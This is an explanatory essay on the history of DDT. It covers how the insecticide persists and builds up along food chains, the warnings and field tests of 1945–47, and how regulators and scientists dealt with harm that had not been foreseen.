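# Precaution and unforeseen ecological harm: the lessons of DDT

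## What DDT is, how a food chain carries it, and what it means to act on incomplete knowledge

DDT (dichlorodiphenyltrichloroethane) is a synthetic insecticide that went on general sale in the United States in 1945. For the next quarter century, farmers, foresters, health officers and householders used it against almost any insect they wanted to kill. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe reported in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* that some birds' eggshells had become lighter and thinner. Researchers traced the change to a breakdown product of DDT, and at the end of 1972 the United States stopped nearly all use of DDT on crops. Its worst ecological effect therefore went unrecognized for 22 years, and American farmers kept spraying it for another five.

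Neglect alone does not explain the delay. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), scientists were warning of possible hazards by the mid-1940s. Few chemicals have had so many people studying them, but nobody had looked for the harm that mattered most.

A precautionary principle is any rule that permits or requires protective action before science has established the harm. Versions vary widely in strength. DDT is the standard case for such a rule because its benefits were large and immediate, while the damage came later, often far from where it was sprayed, and in a form that the safety tests of the day did not measure. The case raises the general question of how to act well before the evidence is complete, and a fair answer can use only what people knew at the time.

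### An insecticide made to last

An Austrian student first made DDT in 1873 while working on a dissertation, but had no use for it. Its development as an insecticide began in 1939 with Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm J. R. Geigy who wanted something that would kill crop pests on contact. In *Über das Dichlordiphenyl-trichlor-äthan (DDT) und neuere synthetische Kontaktinsektizide*, the printed text of his Nobel lecture, Müller (1949) listed seven properties of the ideal insecticide. It should be highly toxic to insects, act fast, do little or no harm to warm-blooded animals and plants, cause no irritation or bad smell, kill as many kinds of arthropod as possible, and cost little. It should also be long-lasting, which Müller explained as having great chemical stability. Pyrethrum and rotenone, two plant extracts already in use, did not last long enough. DDT met every condition except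 speed.

DDT's persistence interfered with the research. Müller tested his compounds on flies in a large glass box, and once he had used DDT in it, new flies died from touching the walls even after a seemingly careful cleaning. He could resume his experiments only after taking the box apart completely, cleaning it again and leaving it in the open air for about a month.

When Müller received the Nobel Prize for medicine in 1948, the presenter, G. Fischer, counted DDT's stability among the reasons for the award. In the *Award ceremony speech*, Fischer called DDT "exceedingly stable" and told of an English major in Germany who had sprayed his window pane against flies. A soldier washed the pane thoroughly the next morning, but it went on killing flies. In *DDT*, a history published by the European Environment Agency, Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues point out that the speech does not mention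 environmental concerns.

The praise made sense for the uses Fischer had in mind, because DDT is stable enough that one spraying of a house wall kills mosquitoes for months. But Müller's list covers the insect, the crop, the user and the price, and does not cover where the substance goes once the pests are dead. Buckley, in *Environmental Effects of DDT*, a case study for the US National Research Council, attributes the unforeseen effects to the same persistence that had made DDT attractive.

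During the war, the American supply of DDT went to the military. According to a 1971 article by Kenneth S. Davis, quoted on the website What Is Missing?, the War Production Board gave up its hold on DDT on 31 August 1945, and government agencies quickly certified it for almost unrestricted use on farms and in homes. That autumn, insecticide makers feared that unscrupulous sellers would give DDT a bad name by diluting it until it no longer worked, as Scientific American's *Manufacturers Worry DDT Will Not Be Used* (1945) reported.

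Americans used about 1,350 million pounds of DDT over 30 years, by EPA's count, or an average of 45 million pounds a year. Annual use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959. By the early 1970s, before the federal order of 1972 took effect, it had fallen by about 85 per cent to just under 12 million pounds, more than four-fifths of which was used on cotton. Use fell because insects had grown resistant and better products had come on the market, though public concern and government restrictions also played a part.

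American factories made much more DDT than Americans used. They produced 82 million kilograms (about 180 million pounds) in 1962, according to *Potential for Human Exposure*, by the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR). Exports rose from 12 per cent of output in 1950 to 67 per cent in 1969.

### Fat, breakdown and food chains

DDT dissolves readily in fat but barely in water. Based on the solubility ATSDR gives, dissolving one gram takes about 40,000 litres of water. If a chemist shakes DDT with water and octanol, an oily alcohol used as a stand-in for body fat, the concentration in the octanol settles at roughly eight million times that in the water. Animals get rid of many foreign substances through urine, which is mostly water, so DDT leaves the body slowly and collects in fatty tissue. ATSDR's *ToxGuide for DDT, DDE, and DDD* (2022) notes that DDT and its breakdown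 product DDE may remain in people for decades after exposure.

DDE forms when DDT loses one hydrogen atom and one chlorine atom, and it has no commercial use. Müller had found that compounds of this type have very little effect on insects, and he warned against letting iron into the product because iron speeds up this breakdown. Yet DDE outlasts DDT and is the compound that thins eggshells. Toxicologists had generally believed that an animal always makes a poison less toxic by breaking it down, Buckley writes, and the discovery that some breakdown products of DDT lasted longer and were sometimes more active helped explain the decline of the birds.

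DDD, another close relative, has a hydrogen atom in place of one of DDT's chlorines. Microbes produce it from DDT mainly where oxygen is scarce, as in flooded soil. Manufacturers also sold DDD as an insecticide, though in much smaller quantities than DDT.

Persistence is how long a substance lasts before it breaks down, usually measured by its half-life, the time it takes for half of it to disappear. ATSDR gives DDT a half-life in soil of 2 to 15 years, depending on the soil, but climate widens that range in both directions. In 13 tropical and subtropical countries, half of the DDT and its breakdown products disappeared within 22 to 327 days. Comparable figures from temperate regions range from 837 days to 6,087 days (nearly 17 years).

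These numbers understate how long DDT lasts. Much of the early loss is evaporation, which moves DDT without destroying it, and air currents have carried it to the Arctic and the Antarctic. Some of the DDT left behind moves into tiny pores in the soil particles, where microbes can't reach it to break it down, so the second half takes much longer to disappear than the first. A field that has lost half its DDT may also have gained a good deal of DDE. Kesic, Elliott and colleagues (2021), in *Continuing Persistence and Biomagnification of DDT and Metabolites*, sampled orchards in British Columbia about half a century after heavy spraying ended. They found residues, the remains of DDT and its breakdown products in soil and tissue, at levels similar to those of the 1990s, although growers in some orchards may have used DDT more recently, judging by the mix of compounds there.

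Because DDT lasts so long and dissolves in fat, it can build up in living things. This is called bioaccumulation, and it happens when a single organism takes in a substance faster than it gets rid of it. A fish in faintly contaminated water absorbs DDT from both the water and its food. It excretes very little, so the amount in its body rises until losses match intake. By then, the concentration in the fish may be thousands of times that in the water.

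Biomagnification is the rise in a substance's concentration from prey to predator along a food chain. It happens mostly because an animal burns much of its food for energy but keeps most of the DDT in its fat, so the DDT from a large weight of prey ends up in a much smaller weight of predator. *DDT and Birds* (Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye, Stanford University, 1988) gives the example of a ton of contaminated fish that becomes 200 pounds of seabirds. If the birds kept all of the DDT, each pound of bird would contain ten times as much as each pound of fish; in practice they keep most of it. The concentration rises again in a falcon that lives on the seabirds. A long life adds to the effect, because a predator takes in a little DDT each day and retains most of it.

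A water sample can therefore contain almost no DDT while the birds at the top of the food chain have high concentrations of it in their bodies, even if they have never been near a spray plane.

### Kinds of ignorance and kinds of error

The people who had to decide about DDT lacked knowledge in more than one way. Under risk, the mildest case, they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For example, a laboratory that gives rats 800 milligrams of DDT per kilogram of body weight can expect about half of them to die, on Buckley's figures. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no sound probabilities. A forester who orders aerial spraying knows that DDT may drift into a stream and kill the trout, but can only guess at the chance. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of some of the outcomes. In 1945, nobody had foreseen that eggshells might become too thin to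 bear the parent bird's weight.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Our forester can reduce the uncertainty about trout by counting dead fish after a trial spraying. Ignorance is harder to reduce by testing, because someone has to choose each safety test's endpoint, the outcome it measures, beforehand. A test that counts deaths within 30 days records no harm to a bird that survives, nests and then breaks its eggs, and repeating the test would not change that.

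Decisions based on incomplete knowledge can go wrong in two ways. A false negative treats a harmful substance as safe, as happened when DDT, which harmed falcons, was released for general farm use. A false positive treats a safe substance as harmful. For example, if a regulator withdraws a spray wrongly suspected of killing bees, growers lose part of their crop with no benefit to the bees. Given the same evidence, a regulator who acts on weaker suspicions will make fewer false negatives and more false positives. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time to gather, and spraying may continue in the meantime.

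Neither term settles whether a use is worth its harm. In January 1944 an American campaign in Naples treated 1.3 million people with DDT and, by Fischer's account, brought a typhus epidemic under control in three weeks. A regulator could be right that DDT damages birds and still be wrong to forbid such a use. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) records that the American order of 1972 exempted public health uses.

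### Four intervals between release and response

"It took 22 years to find out" covers several delays with different causes. Onset is the interval from a technology's introduction to the beginning of the harm. Detection then runs until somebody notices that something is wrong, and attribution until somebody identifies the cause. Together these three intervals make up the discovery lag. The fourth, action, runs from attribution to the response and is counted separately because the cause is already known and the delay is in deciding what to do. Bouwman and colleagues reproduce a similar timeline for DDT in the Baltic Sea, with stages for release, damage, emergence of the cause, action and recovery, but none for detection. A separate detection stage is useful because field observers can notice that a bird has become scarce, but explaining why also takes chemists and experiments.

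Eggshells began to thin within about two years of DDT's civilian sale. Ratcliffe's later paper, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness* (1970), dates the start of the change in British peregrines and sparrowhawks to 1946–47. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, date it to 1947 in the United States. Nearly all of the discovery lag was therefore the time it took to detect the harm and identify its cause. Nobody could have known this at the time. Ratcliffe worked out the date afterwards, partly from old eggs in museums, as Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey* describes.

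Deciding where each interval begins and ends takes some judgement. Ratcliffe described eggshell thinning in 1967, but the feeding experiments that confirmed DDE as a cause came later, so a strict reader could end the attribution interval after 1967. Each harm also needs its own intervals. Foresters learned early that DDT kills fish, and in 1957 the US Forest Service prohibited spraying in specified strips around water on its lands, ten years before anyone published on eggshell thinning.

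## 1939 to 1947: what was known when DDT went on sale

By late July 1945, readers of the Washington Post could know that DDT carried risks. The paper announced on its front page that civilians would soon be able to buy surplus stocks, and the article's first sentence repeated a War Production Board warning not to "upset the balance of nature". In *DDT Disbelievers*, a history of one Georgia community's fight against the insecticide, Conis (2016) found similar warnings in local newspapers and government bulletins.

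Entomologists, army doctors, ornithologists and wildlife officials published cautions about DDT between 1944 and 1947, and much of what they said was right. But they mostly expected it to harm wildlife where it was sprayed and soon afterward, and government biologists looked for harm in sprayed areas during the first few weeks.

### From potato beetles to typhus

Geigy began selling DDT in 1940 as Gesarol, at 5 per cent strength. The next year, a dust with only 1 per cent DDT stopped an infestation of potato beetles in Switzerland, and by 1942 a louse killer called Neocid was on the market, according to Invention & Technology's *The Short-lived Miracle of DDT*. Switzerland was neutral, and Kinkela writes in *DDT & the American Century* (2011) that Geigy gave samples to both the Allied and the Axis powers.

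The American military badly needed a new insecticide because it relied on pyrethrum against lice and mosquitoes, and most of the American supply had come from Japan. Farmers had other reasons to welcome DDT. Pyrethrum cost too much for most crops because workers picked the flowers by hand, so growers used arsenic compounds instead (Russell, 2001, *War and Nature*). One of these, lead arsenate, stuck to leaves and kept killing insects for a long time. Growers were therefore used to long-lasting poisons, and DDT seemed much safer to handle than arsenic.

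The typhus campaign in Naples in the winter of 1943–44 made DDT famous, but later historians have doubted that it deserved the credit Fischer gave it. Anelli, Krupke and Prasad (2006), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, draw on two of them to conclude that pyrethrum and other factors probably did more than DDT. If several measures are under way when an epidemic ends, its end doesn't show which of them worked. DDT killed lice extremely well in early tests, so the doubt is about how much it contributed at Naples, not whether it was useful against typhus.

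The army had good reason to hurry, because typhus had killed about 3 million people during and just after the First World War. Dusting someone's clothes to stop an epidemic is a very different decision from spraying a field every summer, because typhus is an immediate danger and the exposure to DDT is brief. Wartime use gave little evidence of what years of farm use would do.

### What the warnings foresaw

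In February 1945 a special committee of the American Association of Economic Entomologists, the professional body for specialists in insect pests, reported that it expected DDT to kill many useful insects and perhaps create new pest problems. The committee added that too little was known about the effects on plants, animals and soils, and that research had already shown "definite toxicity to cold-blooded animal life including fish and frogs". *DDT and Wildlife* (1945), a note in the Wilson Bulletin, an ornithological journal, complained of "grandiose and ill-planned schemes" and argued that nobody knew enough to justify unrestricted use. In April the US Army and the Public Health Service issued a joint policy statement saying that DDT spread over the countryside would kill more than malaria mosquitoes, and that its effect on the balance of nature, on which farming and wildlife depended, still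 needed study.

The most specific predictions concerned orchards. In New Zealand, the Timaru Herald's *Dangers of DDT* (July 1945) reported an experiment described by the Australian entomologist K. C. McKeown. DDT had killed the codling moths on apple trees and all the parasites of the red mite, another apple pest, but left the mite unharmed. That December, the British insect physiologist Vincent Wigglesworth gave similar examples in the Atlantic Monthly. According to a summary in Time, he described trees turned "literally scarlet" with red spiders after spraying. He also reported that DDT killed the aquatic insects, crayfish and tadpoles that fish eat, and he suspected that insects would in time become harder to kill, as citrus thrips in California had within two years of the introduction of tartar emetic.

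These predictions came true. According to Buckley, DDT killed the ladybird beetles that had kept red mites in check in apple orchards, and the mites multiplied. In southern Italy, houseflies were resistant to DDT in 1947, a year after it had controlled them exceptionally well.

Wigglesworth was not alarmed, however. He argued that chemicals had upset nature's balance before, and that DDT was only the latest and most violent of them. His inference was reasonable given growers' experience with arsenic, where the trouble appeared in the orchard and a grower could change the spray. But it gave no reason to look for harm in predators that lived far from any orchard.

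DDT also raised concerns about human health. In 1946 a symposium held under the US National Research Council concluded that a single oral dose had very low toxicity in laboratory animals. Large doses, though, collected in fat and caused tremors and liver damage. The participants said their "greatest lack of information" concerned chronic toxicity, meaning the effects of long exposure to small residues, and they called for experiments. That year the Food and Drug Administration set a zero tolerance for DDT in milk and warned against using it on cattle feed.

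George Decker, who headed economic entomology at the Illinois Natural History Survey, told the symposium that entomologists had not had time to run the field tests they needed to make exact recommendations. He acknowledged that DDT in fat and milk might be a hazard to people, but urged that such information "should not be given wide publicity" because he feared it would cause unwarranted alarm. He complained that people were already blaming DDT for sore throats and indigestion.

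Another committee of the entomologists' association, which reported in 1947 on insect control and conservation, wrote at more length about birds. The harm it foresaw for them was hunger, because widespread spraying of forests would leave nestlings short of food. It also warned that repeated spraying for mosquitoes could seriously affect life in marshes. The committee accused many entomologists of taking a "narrow and short time view" and asked for caution with all the new synthetic insecticides until somebody had tested their effects on other forms of life and on soil. Anelli and colleagues remark that Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* appeared 15 years later, could have written the report.

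By 1946, scientists knew that DDT stayed in fat, killed fish and lasted on treated surfaces. Nobody seems to have put these facts together and asked what would happen to a bird that ate contaminated fish for years. Warnings about the balance of nature were sound, but too general for a biologist to know which animal to examine or what to measure. They also had little effect on buyers. Time later wrote that the public "kept right on spraying closets, beds, kitchens and household pets".

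### Complaints from Claxton, Georgia

Some people thought DDT was already harming them. Mamie Ella Plyler, who lived on a small farm outside Claxton, fell ill in March 1945 with severe sores in her mouth and throat. Over time she noticed that her family's symptoms began when planes started spraying the neighbouring fields at the end of winter and eased when the spraying stopped in October. Her chickens were dying, and her sister and neighbour, Dottie Colson, lost half her bees. The two women blamed DDT, collected everything they could find on it and wrote to officials for years, mostly between 1948 and 1950.

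Conis reports that the sisters had no direct proof of what the planes were spraying. DDT was not yet on civilian sale in March 1945, so Plyler's first illness probably had another cause. But state records show that DDT had reached Claxton by the end of 1947, most likely for use against a crop beetle. Some of the sisters' later complaints may therefore concern DDT, but we cannot tell from their letters whether it made anyone ill.

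The state could not settle the question either. Lester Petrie, Georgia's director of industrial hygiene, told a colleague that the Claxton troubles were "all in their own minds". Wartime research and the campaigns against malaria and typhus had shown no sign of harm to health, and the poisonings described in medical journals all involved extremely high doses. In one, starving prisoners of war had mistaken DDT for flour and baked bread with it. But toxicologists had developed their methods to find the dose that factory workers could tolerate without serious injury, and those methods were poorly suited to a family breathing spray drift for months. The local health director, W. D. Lundquist, wanted the state to test the women for sensitivity to the chemicals, but no such test existed.

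Petrie looked for better evidence by asking manufacturers to add tracers to their insecticides, so that health officers could tell which spray had caused which illness. Monsanto's medical director answered that it would cost too much. Nobody could therefore prove the case either way, so the side with the burden of proof lost, and in Claxton that was the people under the planes.

### The tests at Patuxent

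The fullest early account of DDT's effects on wild animals came from the US Fish and Wildlife Service. In *DDT: Its Effect on Fish and Wildlife*, Cottam and Higgins (1946) summarized field observations from 12 states and Ontario, along with laboratory tests. Most of the field trials involved a single spraying of forest.

On 5 June 1945 a plane sprayed 117 acres of riverside forest at the Patuxent Research Refuge in Maryland with 2 pounds of DDT per acre. Very little got through the leaves. Glass plates beneath both the trees and the undergrowth caught an average of 0.008 pounds per acre, 0.4 per cent of the nominal dose.

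Observers counted birds in May and June on 31 acres of the sprayed forest, on a control area more than a mile away and on unsprayed land next to the tract. In the first week after spraying, numbers fell by about 12 per cent on the sprayed area, 5 per cent on the control area and 10 per cent on the adjacent land. Cottam and Higgins judged these figures too similar to indicate any effect, and the observers saw no marked differences over the following weeks. The observers were also watching nests that held eggs or young at the time of spraying, 23 in the sprayed area and 12 in the control area, and found no difference in hatching or survival.

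R. T. Mitchell applied a heavier dose directly to nests with a hand sprayer, at a rate equal to 5 pounds per acre. Mitchell sprayed 17 of 34 nests with eggs and 20 of 39 nests with young, and left the rest unsprayed. The eggs hatched and the young grew normally, and no parents deserted because of the treatment.

DDT could kill birds. In Lackawanna County, Pennsylvania, a plane sprayed 600 acres of forest at 5 pounds per acre. Within 48 hours observers found five birds with symptoms of poisoning, all of which died, and two more already dead. The area had 1.6 pairs of birds per acre before spraying but only 0.5 birds per acre on 13 June. On another Pennsylvania tract, sprayed at 1 pound per acre, the count barely changed.

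Fish died at much lower doses. One Patuxent pond treated with a tenth of a pound per acre lost 43 per cent of its fish, and a pond treated with 1 pound lost 80 per cent of its bluegills and 93 per cent of its red-bellied sunfish. After a plane sprayed Island Beach, New Jersey, with about half a pound per acre to kill mosquitoes, an estimated 100,000 small fish lay dead along five miles of shore.

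The laboratory tests measured deaths and visible symptoms. Groups of five field mice ate food containing DDT for 30 days. Those on 0.1 per cent or less showed no apparent effect, while all five on 0.4 per cent had violent tremors and died within about three weeks. Young bobwhite quail were far more sensitive. In a 53-day test, every bird that ate food with 0.05 per cent DDT or more died, and some died even at the lowest level, 0.005 per cent, so the test found no safe dose.

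Cottam and Higgins recommended using less than 2 pounds of DDT per acre in forests to protect birds, mammals and amphibians, and a fifth of a pound or less per acre to protect fish and crabs. They advised users to weigh the value of killing the pest against the harm to other animals, to keep DDT out of streams and lakes, to avoid the nesting season where possible, and to leave some strips of forest unsprayed at first as refuges.

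The researchers knew that this careful advice rested on thin evidence. They warned that repeated spraying might do more damage than their single applications, and wrote that much work remained before anyone could properly evaluate the long-term effects. They were most concerned about farmland, because about 80 per cent of American game birds depended on it and farmers would probably use DDT heavily there. They thought the worst damage to wildlife might well follow. Experiments on crops and orchards were due to start in 1946, after DDT had gone on sale.

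### How little the shrew count could rule out

A reader could easily take too much comfort from these trials, as one result shows. Lucille Stickel trapped, marked and released small mammals on 10 acres of the sprayed forest at Patuxent and on 10 acres of unsprayed forest, in early May and again in mid-June. Captures of short-tailed shrews, which eat insects, fell from 23 to 6 on the sprayed land and from 14 to 8 on the unsprayed land. Cottam and Higgins called the larger drop "of doubtful statistical significance".

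On the control plot, the number of shrews counted fell from 14 to 8, or 57 per cent of the first count. On the sprayed land it fell from 23 to 6, or 26 per cent. Had it fallen there in the same proportion as on the control plot, the second count would have been about 13. The actual count was therefore less than half of what might have been expected without DDT.

With numbers this small, chance alone could produce a large difference. If each capture counts as an independent event, the standard error of the natural logarithm of that ratio is approximately

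√(1/6 + 1/23 + 1/8 + 1/14) ≈ 0.64.

The 95 per cent interval, calculated as 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate on the logarithmic scale and then converted back, runs from 0.13 to 1.59. The data are therefore consistent with DDT removing 87 per cent of the shrews, having no effect, or even increasing their number. By the same calculation, the interval would have excluded "no effect" only if Stickel had caught two shrews or fewer in June, down from 23. The true uncertainty is larger, because captures within one plot are not really independent and the two plots may have differed for reasons unrelated to DDT.

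Cottam and Higgins described the result correctly. But it would be wrong to read "no significant effect" as "safe", because this trial could easily have failed to detect the loss of most of the shrews.

A different weakness of the bird counts was that they could miss many deaths if new birds moved in. In a later experiment that Buckley describes, researchers removed at least half the songbirds from 40 acres of similar Maryland forest early in the nesting season, and other birds replaced them within days. A steady count of singing males was therefore weaker evidence of survival than it seemed. Replacement may have hidden fewer deaths at Patuxent, because the sprayed tract was nearly three times as large and observers also watched the land next to it for signs of movement.

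### Harm that these tests could not detect

More nests and traps would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty but would not have revealed eggshell thinning. DDE thins the shell while the female is forming it, and every nest in the egg experiment already contained eggs. The quail were five weeks old when their test began and about three months old when it ended, too young to have laid.

The choice of species mattered just as much. The most common birds in the Patuxent census were vireos, warblers, flycatchers and other small forest birds that eat mostly insects. Falcons, eagles and pelicans feed higher up the food chain and hunt over areas far larger than 117 acres.

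Observing a field for a few weeks after one spraying also could not show how a long-lasting substance builds up. A limit on the amount sprayed at one time does not limit the amount that accumulates over repeated sprayings. Suppose a farmer applies 1 pound per acre every year, well under the recommended limit, and all of it reaches soil where DDT has a half-life of ten years, which is within the range ATSDR gives. The soil holds 2.8 pounds per acre just after the third spraying and about 7.5 just after the tenth.

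The biologists studied food chains by checking whether animals died after eating poisoned prey. They let bluegills gorge on flies sprayed with DDT, and no fish died. At an Illinois army depot, raccoons ate poisoned crayfish and seemed unharmed. At Island Beach, terns and gulls were "busily feeding" on the dead fish, and observers found no dead birds three days after the spraying. Cottam and Higgins give measurements of DDT from glass plates and filter papers but none from the animals' bodies. Over the next 15 years, other researchers measured residues in animals and eventually showed how they rose from prey to predator.

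Longer trials alone did not solve the problem. Buckley mentions an experiment in which researchers sprayed one area every year for four years and counted its breeding birds. Three species declined substantially and 23 showed no detectable change. These counts showed how local songbirds fared, but not whether spraying harmed predators or their eggs.

Peregrine eggshells had not yet begun to thin in June 1945, so an observer watching the nests would have seen nothing wrong. Researchers could have had early warning only by feeding small amounts of DDT or DDE to captive birds of a sensitive species before they bred, then measuring their eggshells. They did this with kestrels and mallards decades later. Measuring a shell requires no advanced equipment, but in 1945 nobody had a reason to do it.

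### The pesticide law of 1947

In June 1947 Congress replaced its 1910 insecticide law with the *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (FIFRA, 1947). The act required makers to register every pesticide, or "economic poison" in the statute's terms, with the Secretary of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. This requirement took effect for insecticides a year later, almost three years after DDT went on general sale.

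To register a product, a maker submitted the product's name, its label and the claims made for it. The Secretary could ask for descriptions only of tests that supported those claims, so a company that claimed its product killed potato beetles did not have to show how the product affected birds. Large (1973), in *The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*, concludes that Congress mainly wanted farmers to get a reasonably effective product with enough safety instructions to use it.

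The Secretary could object to a product but could not refuse to register it. If its composition did not seem to support the claims made for it, or its label did not meet the requirements, he had to tell the maker what to correct. If the maker insisted in writing that no correction was necessary, the statute required him to register the product "under protest" and send a written warning. He could also cancel an existing registration on his own initiative, but then he had to replace it with a registration under protest. The product stayed on sale unless the government went to court and won.

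Makers took a risk by insisting on registration, because it was no defence against prosecution. A company convicted of an offence it had been warned about faced a fine of up to $1,000, a year's imprisonment for those responsible, or both, and its registration ended automatically. The government could also ask a federal court to seize mislabelled goods without first convicting anybody. But the government had to prove its case, and sales could continue while it prepared. Congress abolished protest registration only in 1964, with *Public Law 88-305*, which let the Secretary refuse to register a product.

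DDT's makers hardly needed this loophole, because it killed the insects they said it killed. The law did require the label to carry any warning that might be necessary to prevent injury to people, other vertebrates, plants and useful invertebrates. In 1947 a manufacturer could write such a warning for fish and bees, because the danger was known and a careful user could keep the spray away from ponds and hives. No one could have written one for the peregrine, because the danger to it was not yet known, and even a farmer who followed every instruction on the label would have added to the DDE in its prey.

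## 1947 to 1962: how residues were found to build up along food chains

For about ten years after the war, most biologists looked for DDT's effects in sprayed areas soon after spraying, as the Patuxent team had in 1945. Buckley writes that research in the early 1950s still focused on acute effects, such as deaths at the time of treatment. Then, in the mid-1950s, robins began dying in Midwestern towns in spring, before that year's spraying had started.

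### Robins and elms

Dutch elm disease is a fungal infection that bark beetles carry from tree to tree. Towns and universities sprayed their elms with DDT to kill the beetles. Some robins died with the tremors typical of DDT poisoning when the crews sprayed, and others died the same way the following spring.

In 1958 R. J. Barker, who studied sprayed elms in Illinois, published an explanation of how the DDT reached robins. Leaves carried it to the ground in autumn, earthworms ate the leaves, and robins ate the worms. According to Buckley's summary, the soil contained up to 18 parts per million (ppm, or milligrams per kilogram), the worms contained 53 to 204 ppm, and dead robins had up to 3 milligrams in their tissues. About 30 grams of worms at 100 ppm contain 3 milligrams. Barker found that summer sprayings of 1.5 and 1.1 pounds per acre could kill robins the next spring. Each was below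 the limit of 2 pounds per acre that Cottam and Higgins had recommended for forests in 1946.

Lucille Stickel, who had trapped the shrews at Patuxent, later reviewed the research on organochlorines, the family of chlorine-containing insecticides that includes DDT. *Organochlorine Pesticides in the Environment* (Stickel, 1968) gives somewhat different figures from Barker's study: 20 to 28 ppm in the fallen leaves, 4 to 194 ppm in various tissues of the worms, and 403 ppm in their crops and gizzards, which a robin swallows along with the rest of the worm. Another researcher found 19 ppm in the top inch of soil under sprayed elms in Wisconsin and 157 ppm in the worms there, about eight times as much.

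The Michigan State University zoologist George Wallace estimated that 185 pairs of robins lived on the campus in 1954, the year elm spraying began there. Birds started dying the next spring, and by the summer of 1958 almost no robins were left. *The Deadly Spray* (Sports Illustrated, 1960) reported that other robins moved in to replace them and died of the poison too. Spraying could therefore keep killing robins from the surrounding area long after the campus's own were gone.

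Healthy animals also carried DDT residues, so finding DDT in a dead robin did not prove that DDT had killed it. Stickel quotes a case involving heptachlor, another organochlorine, in which cattle that had eaten it for 16 weeks were in excellent health with 52 ppm of its breakdown product in their fat, while a calf killed by one large dose had only 2 ppm. During the 1960s, researchers found that residues in the brain were a much better guide, because animals of many species died of DDT at similar brain concentrations. By that test, DDT had killed about nine in ten of 54 robins found dead or dying in sprayed areas.

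In 1964 a programme that had sprayed elms with DDT used methoxychlor, a different insecticide. Fewer robins died, and Wurster, Wurster and Strickland (1965), in *Bird mortality following DDT spray for Dutch elm disease*, attributed the remaining deaths to DDT left in the soil.

### Clear Lake

At Clear Lake, in northern California, the food chain was longer and the insecticide was a different one, DDD. The lake's swarms of gnats did not bite, but they bothered fishermen and discouraged people from building houses there. The local mosquito abatement district first treated the water in 1949. The gnats vanished for several years and then returned, so stronger doses followed in 1954 and 1957, according to Time's *Return of the Grebe*.

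Grebes, diving birds that feed mainly on fish, began to die. More than 1,000 pairs had nested at the lake before the first treatment, and about 30 pairs remained in 1960, according to a passage of *Silent Spring* quoted in the Rachel Carson Landmark Alliance's *Silent Spring's Chapter 4 "Surface Waters and Underground Seas" Discussion and Updates* (2022). Time reports a faster collapse, to 20 pairs within a single year. Carson also wrote that nobody had seen a young grebe on the lake since the last treatment, but according to later counts, the birds began nesting successfully again in 1960.

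E. G. Hunt and A. I. Bischoff published their measurements of DDD at the lake in 1960. Buckley reports these figures:

| Sample | DDD (ppm) | Measured in |
|---|---:|---|
| Water, as first treated | 0.02 | water |
| Plankton | 10 | plankton |
| Plankton-eating fish | 903 | fat |
| Predatory fish | 2,690 | fat |
| Grebes | 2,134 | fat |

The concentration of DDD in the grebes' fat was more than 100,000 times that in the treated water. Yet soon after the last application, Carson wrote, no trace of DDD could be found in the water.

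The table gives concentrations in fat for fish and grebes but not for plankton, so the plankton figure cannot be compared directly with the others. If fat made up 5 per cent of a plankton-eating fish and held all its DDD, 903 ppm in the fat would be about 45 ppm in the whole fish, or about 4.5 times the concentration in plankton rather than 90 times. In fat, the concentration roughly triples from plankton-eating to predatory fish and then falls slightly in the grebes. A grebe could still have a higher concentration in its whole body than the fish it ate, if it was fatter, but the table does not give enough information to tell.

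At Green Bay, on Lake Michigan, fish that researchers collected from gulls averaged 3.0 ppm of DDT, DDE and DDD combined, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Pesticide-Wildlife Studies, 1963* (1964). Adult herring gulls there averaged 20 ppm in the brain, 107 ppm in breast muscle and 2,753 ppm in fat. Concentrations in the gulls' breast muscle were therefore about 36 times those in the fish, and concentrations in their fat were about 900 times those in the fish, so estimates of buildup depend heavily on which tissue is measured.

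Stickel thought "magnification up the food chain" was too simple a description. In lakes and rivers, the largest increase in concentration is often physical, because compounds that barely dissolve in water cling to particles and settle. Bottom mud can hold millions of times the concentration in the water before any animal takes up the compound. Each species then absorbs, breaks down and excretes it at its own rate.

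The scientists who investigated the grebes' deaths found no plausible cause other than DDD. Later researchers have suggested that mercury poisoning may have contributed, so the lake is stronger evidence for the build-up of DDD than for its role in the deaths. In Carson's account, California's health department required the treatments to stop in 1959, although it claimed to see no hazard.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

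The simplest mathematical description of bioaccumulation, a one-compartment model, treats the body as a single well-mixed container. Pharmacologists and researchers who studied radioactive substances in nature already used models of this general kind. Let C be the concentration in the animal, W that in the water and F that in its food. Then

dC/dt = uW + aF − kC.

The first term is uptake from water, where u measures how fast the animal absorbs the compound through its gills or skin. The second is uptake from food, where a is daily food intake as a fraction of body weight, multiplied by the fraction of the residue absorbed. The last term is elimination, where k is the fraction of the residue lost each day.

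If exposure stays constant, C rises until daily losses equal daily intake. This steady state is

C* = (uW + aF)/k,

and an animal that starts with no residue approaches it as

C(t) = C*(1 − e^(−kt)).

The rise is fastest at the beginning and slows as losses catch up with intake. A higher dose raises the final level, but the time taken to approach that level depends only on k.

Buckley quotes an experiment in which fish ate 1 milligram of DDT per kilogram a day and then went back to clean food. After 90 days they still had 73 per cent of their residue. If they lost a constant fraction each day, then e^(−90k) = 0.73, which gives k ≈ 0.0035, a loss of about a third of 1 per cent a day, and a half-life of ln 2/k, or 198 days. Under constant exposure, such a fish would reach 10 per cent of its final level after 30 days and 90 per cent after ln 10/k, or 658 days (nearly 22 months).

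After a 30-day test at a realistic dose, fish would therefore contain about a tenth of the residue that the same exposure would eventually produce. A tester could compensate by feeding them about ten times as much DDT, but would first have to know k, which takes months to measure. Residues take even longer to level off in a predator, because its prey are also still accumulating DDT while it eats them.

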